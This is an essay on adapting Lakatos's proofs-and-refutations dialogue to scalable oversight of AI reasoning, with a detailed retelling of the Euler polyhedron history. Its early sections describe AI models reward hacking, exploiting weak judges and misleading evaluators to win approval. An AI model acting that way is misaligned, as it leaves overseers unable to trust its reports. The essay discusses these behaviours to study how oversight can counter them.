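# Conjecture and counterexample dialogue as a model for overseeing AI reasoning

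## The problem of checking AI reasoning, and the idea of borrowing from mathematics

In a conjecture and counterexample dialogue, one party makes a claim, a second party looks for a case where it fails, and the first party then gives up, defends or changes the claim. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied such exchanges in the history of mathematics, most famously in *Proofs and Refutations*, which is written as a classroom conversation. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) describes him as interested in how counterexamples push mathematicians to develop their concepts, conjectures and proofs.

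The pattern is relevant to AI safety because people increasingly need to check reasoning that they could not have produced and cannot easily follow. If one AI system proposes an answer and another criticises it, a person who could not assess the answer unaided might still be able to settle the points on which the two systems disagree.

Scalable oversight is the general name for methods that help people, or weaker AI models, supervise AI work they could not evaluate unaided. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described the goal as getting reliably correct answers to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. In his example, a language model proposes drug molecules for a new disease. The model might do this better than any person, but its proposals are of little use if nobody can tell the good ones from the bad ones.

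### Why careful reading is not enough

Checking an AI's reasoning is hard partly because the AI may have information its supervisor lacks. Early theory treated this gap as one of computing power, and some gaps of that kind are harmless. For example, a long logical formula may have many yes-or-no variables, and finding values that make it true may take an enormous search. But if an AI finds such values, the supervisor can check them by substituting them into the formula. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) starts from this case, then argues that an AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in having learned facts that people have not. The supervisor can't check such facts by substituting values. Bowman described a set of science questions that specialists can answer but scientists from other fields mostly get wrong, even after half an hour or more with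 a search engine. One question mentioned that a compound was bright yellow, a detail he guessed many papers on such compounds leave out.

Arguments can also be too long to read. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that it may be infeasible to confirm that all of a 50-page proof is valid, but it is often feasible to check whether one step follows from the previous one. Mathematicians have a partial remedy in proof checkers such as Lean, which verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Thinking Like a Mathematician* that their AI agents settled a question about random matching that Joseph Yukich posed in 1989, and that Lean verified the result.

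In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao asks what to do with a long, verified AI proof that nobody understands, not even the people who prompted the tool. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that some mathematicians already complain that AI proofs are "not written for humans". The paper compared AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* and found that, in their choice of earlier results to cite, the AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human ones.

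A proof checker also confirms only the formal statement that someone gives it. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the original question, and much work has no formal statement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out an entire research project in the quantitative social sciences. Assessing the result takes human judgement, and even an expert would find it very hard.

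### Where the reward comes from

Training adds another problem. Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, the output receives a score (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

For some tasks, an answer key or a program can supply the score. A numerical answer can be compared with the key, a proof can be checked in Lean, and code can be run against test cases. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* counts such rewards among the core drivers of recent progress. Creative writing and experimental design have no answer key. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that developers rely on human experts or other AI models to judge such work,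 and that models' abilities lag behind on these tasks.

A judge's verdict is only a proxy for the quality of an argument. If an argument with a hidden gap wins the same approval as a sound one and is easier to produce, training favours the flawed argument. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task, and it is usually called judge hacking when the error lies in the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for human judges, who rely on prior beliefs and intuitions that an advanced system may learn to exploit.

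Training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead their evaluators, a problem that the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* treats as well documented. Tao, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), says that generative AI "optimizes for the appearance of a satisfactory output". Checks that use answer keys or programs can also fail. While running AI debates on a coding benchmark, Elasky and colleagues found tasks whose tests did not match their specifications, so a model could in principle earn full marks on such a task with the wrong program.

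### Proposer, critic and judge

Most schemes that bring in a second AI have three roles. The proposer offers a claim, a proof or a solution. The critic looks for faults in it. The judge, a person or a model, reads the exchange and decides. The best-known scheme is debate, a game in which two AIs argue before a judge and are rewarded for winning. Debate has theoretical guarantees, but they depend heavily on their assumptions. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer without an opponent.

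An exchange of this kind can help someone judge one answer or help train a model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that at deployment, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept what one model has said. Much of the research is instead aimed at training, where each verdict becomes a reward used to update the proposer.

A judge used for training must be far more reliable than one a person consults once. If a judge wrongly accepts one bad proof in fifty, the risk to someone who consults it once is modest. But if the bad proofs it accepts have something in common, such as a crucial step that begins "it is easy to see", training will make such steps more frequent, and the one-in-fifty rate, which held for the old mix of proofs, will no longer apply. Elasky and colleagues caution that, despite their own results, better verdicts do not guarantee better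 models at the end of training. They also point out that accepting a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a good one withholds a reward.

### One case against infinitely many

A small example shows the appeal of the mathematical pattern. Consider the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, starting from 0. The first values, 41, 43 and 47, are prime, and the claim holds through n = 39, which gives 1601. A proposer could write a long and plausible argument that it always holds, and a reader might fail to find the gap. Then a critic offers n = 40, which gives 1681, or 41 × 41. Anyone who can multiply can check this and see that the claim is false, even without finding the gap in the argument.

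A claim of the form "for all x, P(x)" is false if P fails for a single x. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes finding such a counterexample as guess and check, which means proposing a candidate and then verifying it. The guessing may be very hard. A forum discussion, *cat belling problems*, connects this to oversight. It says that the search for a counterexample may run through a huge set of cases while confirming one takes a few steps, and that this difference is one of the intuitions behind debate.

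Counterexamples reduce the work of checking only when a claim is false. The case n = 40 disproves the claim, but forty successes in a row did not prove it. Marro and colleagues build the same limit into their notion of correctness. A confirmed fault means that the answer is wrong, but the absence of one means only that the answer has survived scrutiny so far. They add that some domains, such as subjective evaluation, may not have faults that a judge can check from a short excerpt.

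The proposed method, borrowed from mathematics, is a loop. The proposer makes a claim, and the critic attacks it with a counterexample to the claim itself or to a step in the argument for it. The proposer replies. The judge then rules on the point in dispute, and if the reply has changed the claim, the critic starts on the new version. Ruling on a specific point has an advantage over ruling on the whole solution, because a judge can reject a flawed solution without having found what is wrong with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that most experiments measure only whether the judge's overall verdict was right.

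Lakatos paid particular attention to how the proposer replies to a counterexample, and distinguished several kinds of reply, from surrendering the claim to rebuilding it around the proof step that failed. The prime-number example shows why the choice matters. If the proposer excludes only n = 40, the critic can answer with n = 41, which gives 41 × 43. The proposer then looks for a cause and finds that n(n + 1) + 41 is a multiple of 41 whenever 41 divides n or n + 1, so the proposer excludes all such n. This repair is better because it comes with a reason, but the claim is still false, since n = 44 gives 2021, which is 43 × 47. In the end the proposer may retreat to "n from 0 to 39", which is true and can be confirmed with forty checks. A judge who scored claims only on whether they survived counterexamples would prefer this last version to all the others, even though the original claim covered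 infinitely many cases.

Someone in the audience at Bowman's talk asked why researchers did not imitate peer review, where an author argues for what they believe and a reviewer plays devil's advocate without having to defend a falsehood. Bowman replied that this works among people because we can be fairly confident about the speaker's aims, and that nobody should assume the same confidence about a language model. He thought a criminal trial was a closer comparison, because everyone's motives there are somewhat suspect, though he saw room to move towards the questioner's position. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) moves in that direction by adapting mediation techniques and assuming that the AI experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably. A mathematical dialogue would need either the same assumption or a judge good enough to work without it.

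### What researchers have tested so far

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested Lakatos's full dialogue as a method of oversight. Such a test would need a proposer that can change its claim in response to criticism, a critic that offers counterexamples, and a weaker judge that rules on each dispute. It would also have to measure whether the judge ends up right more often. No one appears to have trained models on the verdicts of such a dialogue either. Several projects do include a large part of the dialogue.

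The protocol of Marro and colleagues comes closest on the checking side, though its purpose is to rank models. The critic must support each objection with a witness, a piece of evidence small enough to check, such as a counterexample to a lemma. Proposer and critic may then argue for up to five turns each, but the proposer only defends its answer and does not revise it. A panel of other models votes on that objection alone, and people decide when the panel is not unanimous. The experiment covered eight models and 352 questions, which the models wrote themselves, across 44 areas of mathematics. When GPT-3.5, by far the weakest of the eight, took over the adjudication, the final ranking hardly changed. This gives some support to the idea that a weak judge can rule on narrow points. It is weaker evidence about errors that no critic raised, since those never reach the judge.

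Elasky and colleagues had a proposer and a critic argue before a weaker judge on code and logic puzzles. Where the critic helped, nearly all the benefit came from its opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The proposer was defending a fixed answer in those rounds, so the result doesn't show whether a longer dialogue would help if the proposer could repair its answer. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), a system for finding unstated limitations in scientific papers, lets the critic revise instead. After a reply on the paper's behalf, the critic must sharpen its objection or concede, and a moderator then rules.

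Other projects use the loop of conjecture and counterexample for discovery. In the workflow of Huang and colleagues, one agent searches for counterexamples and a coordinator changes the intermediate goals in response. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pairs a conjecturing agent with a skeptical one to recover a concept from topology. In *A First Proof Sprint*, Corneli (2026) explicitly likens his process to the one Lakatos described. AI provers, an AI critic and a human dispatcher worked on ten research problems for about 55 hours, and criticism led them to replace an early verdict of "all solved" with a list of proved, partial and conditional results. Alignment researchers also apply the method by hand to their own plans, as *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes. None of these projects measures whether a weaker judge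 reaches the truth.

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested the repair step more directly, on definitions instead of proofs. One model produced a counterexample to a definition of a concept such as "friend" or "to lie", and another rewrote the definition to meet it, for up to fifty rounds on each of 20 concepts. In the fifty-round chains, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its accuracy, as rated by the model Claude Opus 4.5, rose slightly over the first two rounds and then levelled off, while the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. Part of the problem may be that nobody checked the counterexamples during play, so the second model had to rewrite the definition even when the counterexample was invalid, as most were. Having Opus check them would have only partly solved the problem, because it was more lenient than people were. On a sample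 of 60 counterexamples, it accepted 60%, while five human raters accepted 32% on average.

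## How counterexamples reshaped Euler's polyhedron formula

Drucker and Mahowald's models repaired each definition using only the definition itself and the latest counterexample. Lakatos was most interested in repairs that also draw on a proof of the claim, even a faulty one. His main example concerns polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces and straight edges, such as cubes and pyramids. The claim is that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V is the number of vertices (corners), E is the number of edges and F is the number of faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a pyramid with a square base, 5 − 8 + 5 = 2.

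Leonhard Euler published his polyhedron formula in the 1750s after checking it on prisms, pyramids and other families of solids. Lakatos (1963) began retelling what happened next in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, as a dialogue between a teacher and pupils named after Greek letters, with the real history in the footnotes. Three more articles appeared by 1964, and his editors turned the series into a book in 1976, two years after his death. Most of the main speakers represent a policy on counterexamples, and several switch policy when the counterexamples start to undermine their own position.

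### Cauchy's proof, step by step

The Teacher offers a proof based on one that Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave in 1811. It has three steps, and each relies on a smaller claim, called a lemma.

1. **Remove a face and flatten the rest.** Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch what remains flat on a blackboard. Only F has changed, by one, so it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. For the cube this is 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. The flattening lemma is that every polyhedron with one face removed will stretch flat without tearing.
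2. **Triangulate.** Draw diagonals until every face of the network is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube's five remaining squares become ten triangles, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1. The diagonal lemma is that every new diagonal cuts a face in two.
3. **Take the triangles away one at a time.** Removing a triangle takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. Neither changes the total. At the end there is a single triangle, with 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The removal lemma is that these are the only two possibilities and that one triangle is left at the end.

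Many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought Cauchy's proof had established Euler's formula. Ernest de Jonquières wrote in 1890 that it had made the formula "absolutely indubitable". In the dialogue, however, three pupils each doubt one of the proof's lemmas, and the Teacher admits that he isn't sure of any of them. He uses "proof" to mean a thought experiment that breaks a claim into smaller claims. On this view, a proof is useful even when it fails to establish anything, because it gives critics more claims to test.

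### Counterexamples to a step and counterexamples to the claim

The pupil Gamma attacks the removal lemma by lifting a triangle out of the middle of the cube's flat network. One face disappears, but all its edges and vertices remain because they also belong to neighbouring triangles, so the lemma is false. Lakatos calls a case that refutes a lemma a local counterexample, and a case that refutes the claim itself a global one. Gamma's example is only local, because the formula still holds for the cube.

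The Teacher repairs the step by restricting it to *boundary* triangles. Gamma then removes boundary triangles from the same network in an order where the eighth removal takes away two edges and no vertex. This leaves two separate triangles and raises the total from 1 to 2. The Teacher considers saying that he had always meant triangles whose removal keeps the network in one piece, but decides that this would be dishonest. His third version is that *some* order of removal keeps the total unchanged until the last triangle. This version is true but much less obvious than the first, and according to Lakatos's footnote, the first proof of it came in 1941, 130 years after Cauchy had treated the point as trivial.

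Other examples refute the formula itself. The table gives their counts and the step at which Cauchy's proof breaks down.

| Solid | V − E + F | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubical hollow inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | Flattening |
| Picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Flattening |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Flattening |
| Small stellated dodecahedron | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | Flattening |
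| Cube with a smaller cube on top | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | Diagonals |
| Cylinder | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | No stated step |

The small stellated dodecahedron is a spiky solid whose twelve faces are five-pointed stars that pass through one another. The picture frame is a square frame with a joint at each corner, so its front and back each consist of four pieces. Simon Lhuilier, who published the hollow cube in 1812–13, got the idea from a mineral collection in which some crystals had another crystal enclosed inside them.

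### Replies to the picture frame

The pupils in Lakatos's dialogue answer global counterexamples in several ways. These are easiest to compare on a single solid, such as the picture frame.

Gamma argues for surrender, saying that one counterexample refutes a claim as effectively as ten, so the class should drop the formula and try something new. The logic is correct, but the Teacher objects that surrender wastes Cauchy's proof. The proof doesn't apply to every polyhedron, but it may explain why the formula holds for cubes, prisms and pyramids.

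**Monster-barring.** Delta replies that the frame is not a polyhedron. Delta has already tightened the definition several times to exclude the hollow cube and the joined tetrahedra, and now adds another condition, that through any point in space there must be some plane that cuts a genuine polyhedron in a single polygon. A plane through the frame's tunnel always cuts it in two separate pieces. Jonquières proposed this condition in 1890 for the same purpose. Lakatos adds that it also rules out some dented solids that have no tunnel. Another pupil, Alpha, suggests that Delta might as well define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would make the formula impossible to refute but also uninformative. Richard Baltzer had made a similar move in 1860, when he suggested that solids violating the formula were not genuine polyhedra.

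**Piecemeal exclusion.** Beta accepts that the frame is a polyhedron but calls it an exception, and restricts the claim to "all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels". This is exception-barring, which keeps the claim but excludes the cases, or kinds of case, that refute it. When the Teacher asks about the joined tetrahedra, Beta excludes "multiple structure" as well. The cube with a smaller cube on top has no cavity, tunnel or multiple structure, and it refutes the new version. Beta's list was unlikely to be complete because it contained only the exceptions that someone had happened to notice. In 1813, Lhuilier and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, believed they had listed every exception, but they had missed the joined tetrahedra, which Friedrich Hessel described in 1832.

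A blanket ban on tunnels also excludes some polyhedra that satisfy the formula. Suppose the frame has no joints, so that its front is one ring-shaped face and its back another. It then has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) uses this solid to make the point.

Beta's second attempt is a strategic withdrawal that limits the formula to convex polyhedra, those with no dents or holes, because they look safe from counterexamples. The restricted claim is true for ordinary flat-faced solids, but the Teacher objects that it is much weaker than it needs to be. Pushing one corner of a cube slightly inwards makes the solid non-convex without changing its number of vertices, edges or faces. The Teacher also objects that Beta chose the restriction without asking what the proof requires. Beta says that all the lemmas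 are obviously true of convex solids, but they had also looked obviously true of all polyhedra before the hollow cube was presented as a counterexample.

In **monster-adjustment**, Rho accepts the formula and agrees that the frame is a polyhedron, but says that the others have counted wrongly. The clearest example is the small stellated dodecahedron. Rho counts the 60 small triangles visible on the outside as its faces, instead of stars. With 90 edges and 32 vertices, this gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Ludwig Matthiessen claimed in 1863 that he could find hidden faces and edges in any apparent exception, including solids with tunnels. One way to do this for the frame is to treat it as a bar bent round until its ends touch. If the two ends count as faces, and the corners and edges where they meet count twice, the total is 20 − 36 + 18 = 2. Alpha accepts both descriptions of a solid, but the solid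 is still a counterexample under one of them, and Rho prefers the other only because it saves the formula.

In **lemma-incorporation**, the Teacher accepts the frame as a counterexample to the claim and goes back to the proof to find the step that fails. The proof assumes that a polyhedron can be stretched flat once a face is removed. The frame can't be flattened this way, because it would inflate into a ring rather than a ball. The Teacher therefore makes this lemma a condition of the claim. Polyhedra that meet it are called *simple*, and the new claim is that V − E + F = 2 for all simple polyhedra.

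Beta points out that the Teacher's condition is a limiting case of exception-barring. Beta, however, excluded tunnels after seeing a tunnel and had to add a new clause for the joined tetrahedra. The Teacher's condition came from one counterexample but also excludes the hollow cube, the joined tetrahedra and the small stellated dodecahedron, because all four solids break the proof at the same step. A critic would now have to find a solid that violates the formula in some other way.

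Alpha immediately offers a counterexample, a cube with a smaller cube on top, which is simple but has V − E + F = 3. The Teacher goes back to the proof a second time. The diagonal lemma fails because the upper face of the large cube is a ring around the base of the small one, and a single line from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge does not cut it in two. Beta expects the Teacher to restrict the claim to polyhedra with triangular faces, which would exclude even the cube. But the proof needs only that every diagonal cuts its face into two pieces. The Teacher calls such faces *simply connected*, and the claim becomes that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply connected.

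### A counterexample that breaks no stated step

The class now has a theorem that includes both suspect lemmas as conditions, and Alpha thinks it is perfect. Gamma brings back the cylinder, an example that everyone had treated as a joke. It has three faces (top, bottom and the curved jacket), two circular edges and no vertices, so V − E + F is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 rather than 2. Alpha, who had mocked Delta for dismissing counterexamples as "monsters", says that no serious mathematician would call a cylinder a polyhedron.

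If the cylinder counts as a polyhedron, it is more troubling than the frame because it seems to meet every condition. Once the bottom is removed, the rest stretches flat. The diagonal lemma also holds. A diagonal joins two vertices, and the cylinder has no vertices, so it has no diagonals. The statement "every diagonal cuts its face in two" therefore has no exceptions, which makes it vacuously true. The conclusion is false while every stated premise holds, so the counterexample is global but not local.

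The cylinder can refute the theorem without refuting any stated step of the proof only if the conclusion does not follow from the stated premises. The proof must rely on an unstated assumption, which Lakatos calls a hidden lemma. Here, the second step works only if the network has enough diagonals to cut it into triangles. The cylinder's flattened jacket is a ring with no corners, so there are no diagonals to draw and the triangulation cannot begin. Once the class has stated this assumption, the cylinder refutes it, and the faulty step can be identified. Gamma later states the improved theorem with the extra condition that edges must end in vertices.

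Lakatos turns the procedure into a rule. Anyone who meets a global counterexample should give up the claim as it stands, find a lemma that the counterexample refutes, and make that lemma a condition of the new claim. They must also state any hidden lemmas, and they may not dismiss the counterexample as a monster. The rule is based on the idea that a false conclusion must come from a false premise, so if all the listed premises are true, the list is incomplete.

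Gamma thinks any lemma will do if the counterexample refutes it. Another pupil, Lambda, answers that "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would then exclude the cylinder, but it would also exclude the cube, which has 12. Only a lemma that the proof uses gives a reason for the exclusion. The rule is therefore harder to follow than it sounds, because someone has to understand the proof well enough to identify its unstated assumptions. Alpha maintains that these assumptions were in the proof all along and that a mature reader would have known them. Gamma replies that nobody had thought of them until the cylinder appeared.

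The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a repair for each kind of counterexample. If a counterexample refutes a step in the proof but not the claim, the proposer replaces the step. If it refutes both, the proposer makes the step a condition of the claim. If it refutes the claim but no stated step, the proposer looks for the hidden lemma. An overseer could use this as a checklist of how a proposer should answer each kind of objection.

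The method has no rule for when to stop. Alpha complains that stranger and stranger counterexamples will force the class to add ever more trivial lemmas, until the theorem is too long to be useful. Drucker and Mahowald's definitions grew in the same way. Lakatos notes that the definition of an ordinary polyhedron took up 45 lines in the 1962 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Gamma answers that the refutations may stop one day because the class has reached the truth, but nobody will know that they have stopped for good.

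### Getting the lost cases back

Every condition added to a theorem removes some cases from it. The pupil Omega points out that if the class only ever turned refuted lemmas into conditions, it could end up with a safe theorem about very little. The removal lemma, for example, was false for every polyhedron except the tetrahedron, so making it a condition would have left a theorem about tetrahedra alone. The Teacher kept all the other cases by replacing the lemma with a better one. Omega makes this a rule that when a counterexample refutes a step but not the claim, one should look for another step to replace that step.

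The replacement may be an entire proof. Gergonne's proof relies on being able to see all the other faces of the polyhedron at once through one transparent face. Many solids that satisfy the formula are too dented for any face to give such a view, but Cauchy's proof covers them because it treats the surface as rubber that can be stretched. Adrien-Marie Legendre's proof projects the polyhedron onto a sphere from a point inside it, and it covers even fewer solids than Gergonne's. The great stellated dodecahedron, another spiky solid with star-shaped faces, satisfies the formula (20 − 30 + 12 = 2) but is not simple, so Cauchy's proof doesn't explain why the formula holds for it, while Henri Poincaré's proof from the 1890s does.

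Lakatos calls the full procedure the method of proofs and refutations. It combines lemma-incorporation, the search for hidden lemmas and the search for better proofs. Its last rule, which the pupil Zeta proposes, is to look for a deeper theorem under which the counterexample is no longer a counterexample. The picture frame shows how this works. If we glue two ordinary solids, each with a total of 2, together at one face, the two glued faces disappear. The edges and vertices around them merge in equal numbers, so those losses cancel, and the new total is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. If we glue two U-shaped solids together at both ends to make a frame, four faces disappear, and the total is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0.

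This explains why the frame's total is 0. Each further piece glued on at two places lowers the total by another 2, so a solid made from n pieces in this way has V − E + F = 2 − 2(n − 1). Each ring-shaped face of the simplest kind adds 1. The cube with a smaller cube on top therefore has a total of 3, and the frame without joints has a total of 2, because its tunnel subtracts 2 and its two ring-shaped faces add 2.

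The table below compares the replies. Content here means the share of the original polyhedra that the claim still covers.

| Reply to the frame | Wording of the claim | Truth | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Withdrawn | No claim left to assess | None |
| Monster-barring | Unchanged, but "polyhedron" has a longer definition | The frame no longer refutes it; the cylinder still does | Loses the frame and some harmless dented solids, without admitting it |
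| Piecemeal exclusion | "All polyhedra without tunnels" | Still false | Loses all solids with tunnels, including some that satisfy the formula |
| Strategic withdrawal | "All convex polyhedra" | True for flat-faced solids | Loses every dented solid |
| Monster-adjustment | Unchanged | True only under a way of counting chosen to save it | Keeps everything in name |
| Lemma-incorporation | "All simple polyhedra", later with simply connected faces | First version false; second true for flat-faced solids | Keeps dented solids that stretch flat; loses the frame |
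| Proofs and refutations | A new formula that depends on how the solid is built | True for solids that the construction can produce | Brings the frame back |

In both monster-barring and monster-adjustment, the proposer keeps the wording but changes what the words mean, so a judge who looked only at the wording would see no change. A judge who looked only at truth would accept strategic withdrawal, as in the prime-number example. Lakatos's preference for lemma-incorporation and its extensions depends on all three columns and on the reason given for the change. A single well-chosen example cannot show whether a proposer who follows his rules generally ends up with true claims.

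A formula that covers more solids is not always better. The class extends Zeta's formula to solids with cavities, but Gamma calls the result trivial because such a solid just has two separate surfaces whose totals add up. When Alpha asks who decides where to stop, Gamma can only suggest that mathematics should have critics, as literature does.

### Concepts that come out of a proof

Cauchy's proof needed the idea of a polyhedron that can be stretched flat after a face is removed, an idea nobody studying crystals had needed. Lakatos calls such ideas proof-generated concepts. He never defines the term exactly, but Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, concludes from his examples that a definition is proof-generated if mathematicians need it to prove a specific conjecture they consider valuable.

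Another of Lakatos's examples concerns sequences of functions. A convergent sequence of continuous functions (functions whose graphs have no jumps) can have a limit that is not continuous. For example, the functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x between 0 and 1, are all continuous, but their values shrink towards 0 for every x below 1 and stay at 1 when x = 1, so the limit has a jump. The proof that the limit is continuous works if the functions converge uniformly, which means that for any given small distance, all the functions beyond some place in the sequence are within that distance of the limit at every point. Werndl explains that the concept of uniform convergence is justified because the theorem holds with it and fails with the more obvious notion of convergence at each point separately.

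A proof-generated concept can be wider than the one it replaces. The pupil Pi observes that Cauchy's argument works on a globe with a political map on it, as long as no country or sea is ring-shaped. Both the borders and the countries can be curved. Nobody had thought of a globe as a polyhedron before, but it satisfies the conditions of the theorem. Lemma-incorporation has therefore extended the claim in one direction well beyond its original cases, and the table's measure of content does not record this extension.

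Pi also defends Delta. When Euler stated the formula, people had in mind solids that were convex or only mildly dented, and the formula was true of those. The critics brought in frames and hollow cubes, which a loosely worded definition admitted. In Pi's view, Delta kept the old concept throughout, and the critics stretched it without saying so. Pi still prefers the critics' way, since without their examples nobody would have learned anything new about solids. On this argument, someone who bars monsters may be honestly reporting what the claim meant, and the weakness of monster-barring is that it adds nothing to what anyone knows.

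A critic who may stretch the meaning of any word can refute any claim. The sceptical pupil Kappa refutes 2 + 2 = 4 by ordering two articles of two pounds each, which arrive in a one-pound box, so the package weighs five pounds. Another pupil, Theta, answers that critics should be free to stretch some terms but not others, and that stretching should stop once it destroys more than it teaches. The dialogue ends without a rule for deciding which stretching to allow. Anyone who wants to use such exchanges for oversight will need one, because a judge has to decide whether a critic has found a fault in a claim or changed its meaning.

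### Objections to Lakatos's account

The classroom conversation is fictional, and much of its order of events is not historical. Lakatos calls it a "rationally reconstructed" history. In one footnote, he concedes that Pi's account of the early concept of a polyhedron is historically false, because Johannes Kepler had described star-shaped solids in 1619, long before Euler's formula. Lakatos adds that this should not worry anyone, since real history is often a caricature of its rational reconstruction. He also has Omega quote Galileo, and says in a footnote that he could not trace the quotation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the quotation is made up, and reports that much of the criticism of Lakatos has been about whether reconstructed history counts as history.

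The footnotes show that the real events moved much more slowly than the dialogue, where every objection gets an answer within minutes. August Crelle was still "proving" the formula for all polyhedra in 1826–27, more than a decade after Lhuilier had published his exceptions. Hessel rediscovered most of those exceptions in 1832 without having read Lhuilier, and in 1858 Poinsot still had not heard of the cube with a smaller cube on top. By Lakatos's own account, the practice of going from a counterexample back to the proof was virtually unknown in the informal mathematics of the early nineteenth century. This weakens any claim that mathematicians advanced by following his method. It matters less for the comparison of replies, which rests on counting corners and edges and would be the same in any century. If anything, the delays support a procedure that requires a proposer to answer objections.

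A second worry is that the pattern may fit only some of mathematics. The Teacher partly concedes this, saying that a proof in a mature theory may simply establish the original claim, and that proving and improving go together mainly in young, growing theories. Werndl, citing the philosopher Brendan Larvor, notes that Lakatos also says in his doctoral thesis that his account does not apply to all of mathematics. Mary Leng has argued that the idea of mathematics driven by counterexamples may suit older work better than twentieth-century work. David Corfield held that Lakatos never meant to cover established modern branches, but Werndl finds this implausible because Lakatos himself applied his ideas to modern mathematical logic and measure theory.

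The logician Solomon Feferman made a related criticism in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics* (1978). He argued that Lakatos's pattern captures only part of how mathematics develops, and that formal logic explains features of finished mathematics that Lakatos says little about. One reason to expect such limits is that the pattern suits claims of a particular form. Theta describes the class's conjecture as the unsophisticated kind, "all As are Bs". A single counterexample cannot refute a claim that something exists, or that one method usually works better than another.

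Werndl's own objection comes from ergodic theory, a twentieth-century field that studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. She examined how mathematicians justify its main definitions of randomness and found that proof-generation was only one of several ways. Some definitions are worth having because they capture an existing idea that helps to describe the natural world, which she calls natural-world-justification. She also identifies condition-justification and redundancy-justification. The same definition may have different justifications in different arguments, so it would be a mistake to reject one merely because no proof produced it. But she agrees with Lakatos that monster-barring, exception-barring and monster-adjustment are worse replies to counterexamples than proof-generation, because they ignore how the conjecture is proved and so leave it unclear whether the repaired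 conjecture is true.

The editors of the 1976 book disagreed with Lakatos about certainty. They held that mathematicians now have fully rigorous methods of proof, and that "There is no serious sense in which such proofs are fallible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this, but adds that such a proof shows only that the theorem is true if the axioms are, and that it depends on agreeing not to stretch the logical terms. This matters for AI systems that write proofs in Lean. If every premise is explicit and the conclusion follows from them, a counterexample to the conclusion must refute one of the premises, so a case like the cylinder cannot arise inside the proof. It can still arise if the formal definition of a polyhedron differs from what the person asking had in mind. Most reasoning reaches an overseer in ordinary prose, where hidden lemmas are as much of a problem as they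 were for Cauchy.

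## Dialogue rules and programs built on Lakatos

The pupils in Lakatos's classroom argue about what counts as a fair reply during the discussion itself, but a program needs its rules beforehand. Someone has to specify which moves are legal, what each move changes, and how to work out which claims stand when the exchange stops.

Alison Pease, a computer scientist, has worked on this problem with several groups of colleagues. Some of Lakatos's replies look fairly easy to program. Monster-barring needs only a vague word that is central to the claim, and a new definition of it. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* gives "even number" in Goldbach's conjecture and "finite group" in Lagrange's theorem as examples. Lemma-incorporation is harder because, to turn the faulty step of a proof into a condition of the claim, a program needs the proof in separate steps, with a record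 of which steps depend on which. Pease and her colleagues outlined such a representation of Cauchy's proof in *Bridging the gap between argumentation theory and the philosophy of mathematics* (2009), using argument structures that another researcher, Haggith, had developed. They also connected those structures to Lakatos's methods.

### Moves and commitments

Pease, Lawrence and colleagues (2017), in *Lakatos-style collaborative mathematics through dialectical, structured and abstract argumentation*, turned Lakatos's theory into a dialogue game, an exchange with rules about who may say what and when. They objected that existing theorem-proving programs aimed at sound proofs rather than understandable ones and ignored the social side of mathematics. The game was meant to let people and programs work on a proof together. Amidei, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Trial and Error Mathematics*,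 describe it as a game between a Proponent (the proposer) and an Opponent (the critic), in which several speakers may share a role and the two sides may swap roles.

Two members of that team, Pease and Joseph Corneli, also worked on a simpler version. In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Concept Blends in Combinatorial Creativity*, Confalonieri, Corneli and colleagues proposed using Lakatos's moves to discuss computer icons, such as whether a magnifying glass over a page means "preview this page" or "find in this page". When a conjecture is challenged with a counterexample, the proposer either surrenders or gives one of the other replies, and the exchange can end in acceptance.

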